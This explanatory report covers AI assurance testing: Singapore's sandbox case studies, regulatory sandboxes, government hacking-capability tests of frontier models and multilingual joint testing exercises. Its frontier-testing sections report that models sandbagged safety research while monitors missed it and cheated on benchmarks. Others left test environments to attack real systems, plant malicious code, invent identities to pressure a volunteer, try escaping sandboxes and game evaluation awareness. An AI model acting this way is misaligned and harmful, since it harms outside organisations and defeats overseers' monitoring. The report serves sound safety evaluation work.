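### Risks, test data and obstacles

Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Deployers named inaccurate or incomplete output for 15 of the 17 applications, harmful content and breaches of industry or company rules for nine each, and unfair bias for five. They named security and data leaks for only three each, perhaps because 12 of the applications served an organisation's own staff.

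Testers used standard benchmarks for only five applications, mainly to check for toxic content, data leaks and insecure code. A public benchmark can include prompts that invite abuse but not questions about a bank's internal handbook. For most applications, the testers used simulated conversations, application-specific data, or both.

Finding or writing that data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 pairs. It takes expertise, as a later case shows. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a test of a legal question-answering system. In this field, a newer ruling can supersede an old one, and a small change in the question can change the correct answer. A general-purpose generator may therefore supply wrong answers with its test questions.

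Five pairs also had trouble with slow or limited connections to the application, and five with confidentiality. Four struggled to get enough of the experts' time, and three got different answers to the same question on different runs. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports that nobody had foreseen how the volume of test prompts would affect the company's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests.

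Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred cases. That is enough to find common faults. But catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts per risk. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000. That is far too few, because a system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 prompts without a failure. With 300 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is 3%.

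### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) covers a tool at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The tool, built on a version of Anthropic's Claude, extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, from a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue. It also uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next examination. The hospital wanted to use the tool widely without a person checking every summary.

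The hospital already graded the summaries with an open-source metric but wasn't sure the scores matched expert judgement. Such metrics may give every fact the same weight. A summary with seven of the eight facts right would then score 88%, even if the wrong one was the number of polyps, an error that could invalidate the recommendation.

The testing firm SoftServe built a more detailed test:

1. Hospital staff and specialists prepared the correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports.
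2. The hospital changed the tool's instructions slightly so that it listed the eight facts in a format a program could read.
3. SoftServe turned the guidelines into a program that works out the recommendation from the facts.
4. Scripts compared the tool's facts and recommendations with the experts', and checked whether each recommendation followed from the tool's own facts.

This design needs no LLM judge, so the same output always gets the same grade. But the program must also be correct, and SoftServe found that it didn't cover some unusual cases. The testers also skipped a planned check of whether the experts' answers were consistent.

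The scores are confidential, but the case study reports that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after extracting a fact wrongly. This can happen because different findings may lead to the same advice. For example, if either one large polyp or many polyps call for an early return, the tool can misread the size and still give the right advice for a patient with many polyps. The same error would lead to the wrong advice for a patient with one large polyp.

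The case study also suggests that extracting the facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. The evidence is weak because the facts extracted one at a time belonged to the answer key.

The work took about 30 hours. Even if the tool had made no mistakes on 100 reports, its error rate could still have been 3%, which is high for a tool meant to work without a person checking every summary. The testers thought 100 reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones, and mentioned 1,000 as a target.

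They proposed repairs but did not report making any. One proposal was to show the source text beside each fact so that a doctor can check it quickly. Another was to send summaries with low confidence scores to a person. That helps only if the scores tend to be lower when the tool is wrong, which would need a separate test.

### A Thai bank group's staff assistant

Jingjai is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits at KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank KBank. It is supposed to give facts but not recommendations. Employees write to it in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, or Thai spelled with Roman letters. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, the testing firm Vulcan combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and these four formats into 1,276 test cases. Vulcan repeated identical attacks in separate sessions to catch failures that occur only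 sometimes.

Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. The case study gives no rates, and each format had only 319 cases. If the rates were 13% and 10%, for example, and the cases were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost a quarter of the time even if the system were equally safe in both languages. Vulcan's earlier test at the manufacturer also found safeguards that held in English but failed in Chinese. This makes a real difference more plausible, although the same firm ran both tests.

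Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that this was because the chatbot didn't fully understand them. A preliminary check had rated the chatbot proficient in all four formats, so the check was evidently too easy. To avoid mistaking poor comprehension for security, testers can report how well a system answers ordinary questions in each language alongside how often attacks succeed. Poor comprehension didn't reliably protect the chatbot. In one Romanised Thai conversation, it began to describe its internal tools and search settings.

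Other failures depended on local knowledge. Jingjai generally handled well-known sensitive topics, such as insults to the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia, but showed bias against rural people. When a tester asked it in Thai to write a fortune-cookie message that included the best stocks to buy, it named specific securities, which could count as regulated investment advice when it comes from a bank. The case study recommends stronger controls but reports no changes to the chatbot.

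### A fix and a retest

AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how an application was tested and repaired. The voicebot plays a patient so that medical students at Nanyang Technological University can practise clinical interviews. The testing firm Knovel Engineering tried to make it drop its role, for instance by announcing that the simulation was over. Knovel also asked it the same 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice.

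The school's fixes made the voicebot better at resisting manipulation but also made its handling of English and Chinese less stable. A retest limited to the original fault would have shown only the improvement. The voicebot also responded the same way to all three tones, a shortcoming in a tool meant to teach empathy. Knovel spent 30 days on the work because it tested many combinations by hand.

### Costs and pass marks

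Three more case studies from the pilot, all by the AI Verify Foundation (2025), give figures for chatbots that serve the public: *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant*, *AskMax* (about Changi Airport's chatbot) and *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (about an insurer's chatbot).

| Application | Test cases | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy summaries | About 100 | About 30 hours |
| Health information chatbot | About 1,250 | About four weeks, and $221 for computing |
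| Staff assistant (Jingjai) | 1,276 | About two weeks for the testers and four for KBTG |
| Airport chatbot, adversarial tests only | About 27,000 | About 100 hours, plus a week of the developer's time |
| Road safety chatbot | 160,000 | About 46 hours, and under £1,000 in model fees |

The number of cases is a poor measure of the effort a test takes. The insurer's testers had LLMs write many of the questions and grade nearly all the answers, while the hospital's experts had to establish the correct answers for every report. A larger automated test isn't necessarily more informative, because adding questions doesn't make the LLM's grading more accurate.

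The insurer's testers found that the chatbot often invented content and refused reasonable questions about road safety. They could see only its final answers, so they struggled to find out why. The hospital's testers, by contrast, could compare the intermediate facts.

Even with plenty of results, testers may not know what counts as good enough. The airport's testers found no accepted threshold for a public chatbot's resistance to attack. The health chatbot's testers graded its answers from 1 to 5 and warned that an average of 4.9 could hide critical risks. 500 answers would average 4.9 if 488 scored 5 and the other 12 scored 1 for complying fully with a dangerous request. A limit on the number of answers with the worst grade would be a better pass mark than an average.

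### The permanent sandbox

Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each engagement lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the pilot and sandbox together had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. By then, Singapore had also announced a scheme to accredit testers.

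IMDA's Starter Kit provides the baseline guidance. Its 2025 version covered all five of the current risks except biased decisions. Participants can depart from the guidance, but IMDA asks them to explain which parts they found irrelevant.

The sandbox's rules limit what readers can learn from it. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester, who publish limited details in a set format. Applications must also add something new to the organisers' knowledge, so the 30 applications are not a representative sample. Even if 20 of them had leaked data, readers could not conclude that two-thirds of all chatbots do.

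Companies that volunteer for outside testing probably differ from others, since they may already be more careful than most. The testing firms hope to win customers, and one of the organisers' aims is to support a market for testing services, so both have reason to favour accounts in which testing found something useful. There is less reason to doubt the particular problems described, since few banks would falsely report that their own chatbot had recommended stocks.

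The cost figures also may not match normal commercial prices. Some testers worked for free, which may have led them to limit the work. But some of the hours went into connecting the application to the tester's software for the first time, which should take less time in a second test.

### AI agents that use a computer

Singapore's government and Google ran a separate sandbox for about four months from August 2025. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the results for three tasks:

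- **Checking government websites.** The agent correctly identified inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses that the testers had planted.
- **Testing chatbots for safety.** Agents ran large numbers of tests in various languages and formats, with much less manual work but some errors.
- **Applying for social assistance.** The agent could guide applicants or social workers through complex forms.

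The testers planted the faults themselves, so they could calculate the agent's recall and count its false alarms. The summary gives neither figure and no error rate for the other two tasks. It shows that the agents could do the work, but an agency couldn't use it to decide how many staff to keep for checking.

The sandbox also identified indirect prompt injection as a prominent security risk, and found that working from screenshots may not be accurate enough for pages dense with information. It recommends matching supervision to the possible harm. A person may need to approve a high-risk action in advance, while a later review can be enough for a reversible, low-risk one. For social assistance, an agent might fill in a draft by itself but submit it only after the applicant approves.

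### Sandboxes run by regulators

In Singapore's assurance sandbox, a regulator may observe the tests, but participants can decline this, and nobody certifies the application. A regulatory sandbox gives the authority a larger role. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, which countries may set up jointly. The Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year, to August 2027.

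The firm and the authority first agree on a plan for developing and testing the system. The authority then supervises the work and explains what the law requires. At the end it writes an exit report, which the firm can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't face administrative fines for infringing the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for harm to other people. The exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, so the published reports may be as selective as Singapore's case studies.

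Britain has sandboxes for particular sectors. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, started its AI Airlock in 2024 to work out with developers what evidence they should provide for AI medical devices. The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing supports financial firms that are ready to use AI in real markets. Unlike a private test, such a scheme lets the supplier of a hospital chatbot ask the regulator early on whether 100 labelled reports would be enough evidence.

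## Tests of the most capable models before release

A hospital can test its chatbot on the job it's meant to do, but a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has no single intended use. People will use it for homework, contracts, software and many things that nobody planned, perhaps including crime. Testers therefore examine the worst the model could do in the hands of somebody who wants to cause harm, and how it behaves when it works alone for hours with few restrictions. They test both because how much damage a model could do is separate from how readily it ignores its instructions. For example, a model might be able to break into a company's network but never do so unasked.

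### Bringing out a model's full ability

Testers first need access to the model, preferably before its public release. According to the think tank CEPA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, access to their models before deployment.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give testers a version of the model with weaker safeguards, or none. The ordinary version might refuse to attack a computer, which would not show whether it could. Testers need to measure that ability because a criminal may find a prompt that gets past the refusals. Results from a version without safeguards therefore describe something near the worst case rather than the product that customers use.

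The tester then gives the model tasks in an isolated environment and compares the results with what human experts can do. For hacking tasks, this is often a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to break into step by step.

Because testers can't let anyone try to make a biological weapon, they may measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a similar but harmless task when a model helps them. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a laboratory procedure with ordinary internet access, and 25% complete it with the model's help. Testers need about 97 beginners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, by the formula for comparing two groups. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the methods are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on draft guidance.

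*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test of ability gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A successful attack shows that the model can break into the network, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Suppose a model needs 150 million tokens (short pieces of text) to complete an attack, but the test stops at 100 million. The model will fail every time, and the rule of three will give a low upper limit on its success rate that applies only to attackers who also stop at 100 million. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast that ability seemed to be growing.

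A model can also perform below its ability without any fault in the test. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that finds the answer to a hacking test online gets credit for a break-in it didn't carry out, and UK AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Testers therefore have to review what the model did as well as count its successes.

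### Two government tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users already had access to the model, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The timing was sensible because a company can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

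One of the two tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It presents 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards running any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable model at hacking among those with public weights. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the most capable models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

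The other test was The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best earlier model had done so in seven of ten.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Even so, that success is probably more informative than the average step, because it shows that the model can carry out the whole attack, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

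NIST lists several limits of the evaluation. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

UK AISI removed the last of these limits in Zero Energy, a harder range it built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed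 every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is above 78%, with 95% confidence. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every attempt was on the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was monitoring the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, which most attackers could afford.

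The results also show how quickly such tests become too easy. No model had completed The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026, but by December two models had solved the test's much harder successor.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra's ability in its own investigation. It decided that the model met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed safeguards against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

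### When models under test entered real systems

The second danger had already occurred. In the summer of 2026, three developers and UK AISI disclosed that models had acted against outside systems during security tests. The table's entries for OpenAI and Meta come from eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and those for Anthropic and UK AISI come from their own accounts.

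| Source of the disclosure | How the model reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | It exploited an unknown flaw in the test infrastructure | Models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in search of benchmark solutions |
| Anthropic, July to September | A testing partner's environment had the wrong settings | Models entered real organisations' systems in four incidents |
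| UK AISI, August | The testers had allowed access | Agents tried to slip malicious code into public software |
| Meta, August | A testing firm's environment had the wrong settings | A model exploited a weakness in an outside service |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the most detail. Each model was told it had no internet access and had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

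In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It changed its mind after rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points within the incident. When the researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless.

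The wrong settings made the incidents possible but don't fully explain them. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done or to pursue any goal beyond the assigned task.

The incident at UK AISI began with 122 test runs of seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier.

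By these counts, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This isn't a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. However, agents broke the rules even in runs where they had everything they needed.

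### Isolating and monitoring the tests

The incidents would have taken different precautions to prevent. A tester can catch wrong settings by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run. This check wouldn't have helped OpenAI, whose models broke through an existing barrier, or UK AISI, which had deliberately left the connection open so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would.

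UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. AISI now also checks that each task has a solution within the rules. This check seems worth doing everywhere, since an impossible task produces a meaningless score and gives a persistent agent a reason to look outside the permitted area.

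Closer isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent that can't download new tools may do worse than a real attacker's agent would, which makes the lower bound on its ability less informative. Testers can recover some of the realism by copying the necessary tools and websites into the closed environment. They can't copy everything, but when a model may attack strangers, it is better to isolate it too much than too little.

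Laboratories need to check past tests too, because they can't say that no serious incidents occurred if they haven't looked. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three incidents and missed a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious.

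### Testing how a model behaves

After the incidents, testers needed to find out whether other models would act similarly, without putting real systems at risk. One solution is to simulate everything the model interacts with. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), LLMs generated the replies from the network, websites and people while GPT-6 Astra worked on a security exercise. UK AISI ran the test before the model's public release, with the filters against hacking switched off.

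In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes created false identities and tried to put malicious code into simulated software projects. It ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, a higher rate than UK AISI found for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). This result is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't predict how often attacks would happen with ordinary users, who rarely ask a model to attack anything and who get a version with the filters on.

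Anthropic built similar exercises that could only be solved by breaking the rules. It measured the share of runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system or deceiving a person. It also tested whether models would try to escape a closed environment during ordinary programming work.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the closed environment |
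|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did better on both tests. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the program that ran the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task, either. Anthropic had never run such a test before the incidents, and its checks before release had not detected any sign of misbehaviour this severe.

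### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 60% of tests, and breaks the rules in 1% of those and 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work. The tester will measure a rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, less than half the 10% to expect in use.

Tests can also overstate the harm a model would do. In every run of Anthropic's security exercise in which a model did severe harm, the model reasoned in writing that some part of the situation was fake. Claude Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but explained away the people as bots or actors. These conclusions happened to be correct, so the exercise may exaggerate how badly the model would treat real people. However, the model had also used the same excuse on the real internet.

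Counting such remarks is the most common way to measure evaluation awareness, but it is imperfect because a model doesn't write down everything that affects its actions. The count also doesn't show whether a model can tell tests from real situations. Suppose a model is shown 100 of each, and it labels 90 of the tests and 80 of the real situations as tests. A study that used only the tests would report 90% awareness, even though the model labels most situations as tests whether or not they are.

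Anthropic replayed records of the incidents to several models and asked whether the systems were real. On two of the records, Claude Mythos 5.1 answered correctly about 65% and 79% of the time, while Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right at most 22% of the time. On a third record, nearly all the models were right almost every time. A single figure for a model's evaluation awareness would not show this variation between situations.

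Evaluators respond in several ways:

- They make tests more realistic. Simulated colleagues whose messages read like an LLM's can give a test away.
- They remove clues about who is testing. This is hard to do thoroughly. UK AISI put an agent in a closed environment with countermeasures in place, and the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together some of the institute's research history.
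- They change the clues and rerun the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. If a model behaves the same whether the evidence points to a test or to reality, awareness matters less.
- They examine the model's internal activity for signs that don't appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic's results from this method were only weakly suggestive.

A model's reasoning can also mislead the automated monitors that read it. Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on records of the incidents, and they missed the worst one because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks only the model's actions would avoid this particular mistake.

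None of these methods removes the problem, and developers have begun to say so in their reports. In a note added six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

### The American arrangements

Governments can test only the models they have access to. In May 2026, CAISI added to its earlier partnerships by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow government experts to evaluate models before release, in classified settings if necessary. NIST reported at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and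 according to NIST it leads the unclassified evaluations of risks to national security.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a separate, classified process. A small group of national security officials must create a secret benchmark of hacking ability, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). A model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline and that participation is voluntary.

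The Federation's main criticism is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the process, while federal agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, since none are public.

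Keeping the benchmark classified keeps its tasks out of training data, and a public list of the most dangerous tasks might help attackers. But errors can go unnoticed in a private benchmark, as they did in FrontierMath, and a classified benchmark has even fewer readers. The research centres already have secure facilities, so they could check the benchmark for errors without publishing anything. Doing this in advance would not use up any of the 30 days.

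An October plan that accompanies an accord with six developers may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would bring in more technical expertise, but companies would help write the standards for their own products.

### Investigators with access to company records

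Outside testers usually see a model near the end of its development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The summer's incidents support this, since the models caused harm before or outside any public release.

An outsider needs access to a company's records and staff to look into such risks. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, this access for an independent investigation of Anthropic's incidents. METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. UK AISI also plans to have METR review its own incident.

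Such access lets an investigator check things that can't be learned from the finished model alone. Anthropic came across the records of the fourth incident, which its first search had missed, while assembling material for METR. An investigator with only the finished model could have repeated the security exercise but could not have found the missing case.

METR's access depends on a contract, and any extension requires Anthropic's consent, though Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Readers can judge the findings better if METR discloses whether it asked for any records it didn't receive.

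## Whether different laboratories reach the same result

A test result may partly reflect how the tester works, however much access the tester has. In other measurement sciences, several laboratories address this by testing the same item, such as a blood sample, and comparing their results. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same method, staff and equipment, while reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories do the test.

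Suppose one laboratory runs a safety test on a chatbot three times and gets pass rates of 61%, 62% and 63%, while another gets 71%, 72% and 73%. Each laboratory's results are repeatable, so neither has reason to suspect a problem, but their results are ten points apart. One might use a more lenient LLM judge or a narrower definition of harm. The chatbot itself may also differ. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, warns that hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one limits how much text the model can read at once.

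### Chatbots in ten languages

The network has run three joint exercises to improve its methods. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that examined whether chatbots' safeguards work in languages other than English. Institutes translated up to 699 prompts into nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override the safeguards. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An LLM judge graded the answers, and then people at the institutes graded them too.

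The human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where the English results were worse. The models did worst on attempts to override their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

The judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when a chatbot gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge counted the warning as sufficient. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The chatbot explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice, an answer the judge graded as acceptable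 and the human grader did not.

The institutes also tried to keep human grading consistent by having graders use a common guide and discuss borderline cases, but most languages had few graders and little cross-checking. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different grades, the answers themselves differed in over 80% of cases, so graders' subjectivity was not the main cause of the different grades.

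Two graders in different countries can also disagree without either being wrong. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A Canadian grader could accept an answer that a grader in a country where the poem is still in copyright should reject.

Singapore ran most of the tests, so the exercise provides more evidence about graders than about laboratories. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different set-ups, but the main findings don't include a figure for how much the results changed.

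### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools across nine languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 156 tasks per language.

Some users asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others made an innocent request, but a file or website contained a hidden harmful instruction, which the agent had to resist without refusing the original request. The remaining requests were innocent but risky. For instance, a user might ask the agent to send information to a contact who shared a name with another, and the agent had to ask which one the user meant.

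A larger model with closed weights passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. A smaller model with open weights averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Each language's figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, which gives a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

An agent with a pass rate of 46% may have done harm in fewer than 54% of tasks, because refusing an innocent request or being unable to use the tools also counted as a failure. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

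A model can also score higher on safety because it is less capable. Canada's institute found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, as with the Thai bank group's chatbot and Romanised Thai. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Combining results from different kinds of task hides such effects. In Hindi, the larger model did 10 percentage points better than the smaller one on harmful requests (41% against 31%), but 50 points better on hidden instructions (61% against 11%).

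Laboratories can even calculate pass rates differently. The Canadian contribution gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, and the French one gives it as 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but it could come from excluding tasks that graders found impossible to assess. The lower rate is 89 out of 156 tasks, and leaving out eight would give 89 out of 148, or 60%.

### Correcting a lenient judge

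Two LLM judges also graded the agents. According to UK AISI, they disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They were more lenient than the humans in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin. One agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed such behaviour as partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task.

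To see what a 23% disagreement can do to a score, suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and handles 400 of them safely. The judge's grades are as follows:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 380 | 20 |
| Human: fail | 210 | 390 |

The judge and the humans disagree on 230 tasks, or 23%. The judge passes 590 tasks, so it reports a pass rate of 59% when the true rate is 40%. If the 230 errors had been evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails, the judge would have reported 40%. A tester therefore needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their number.

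A lenient judge also makes systems look more alike. The judge here passes 95% of safe attempts and 35% of unsafe ones. It would give a second agent with a true pass rate of 20% a score of 0.95 × 20% + 0.35 × 80% = 47%. The real 20-point gap between the agents would be measured as 12 points.

Human graders can correct the score without grading everything. Suppose they grade a random 200 of the 1,000 tasks and find 42 that the judge wrongly passed and 4 that it wrongly failed. The judge's pass rate in the sample is then (42 − 4) ÷ 200 = 19 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's overall pass rate of 59% gives a corrected rate of 40%. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques that NAAIMES suggests for improving reliability.

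The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 7 points, so a judge this poor saves the humans hardly any work. If the judge disagreed with the humans in only 5% of cases, the margin would be about 4 points.

The correction assumes that the human grades are right, which is less certain for agents than for exam questions. For instance, graders in the joint exercise disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The correction also has to be measured again for each language and kind of task, because a correction for leniency would make the Mandarin results worse.

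### How settings change a score

In the exercise's cybersecurity strand, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models, labelled E and F, hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). Each model tried every task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one test setting at a time to examine its effect.

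On about half of the Intercode tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A score from one attempt per task could therefore change noticeably on a second run. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so testers with money left would do better to add tasks than more attempts. As with attack success rates, they also have to say whether they report the average over all attempts or count a task as solved after a single success.

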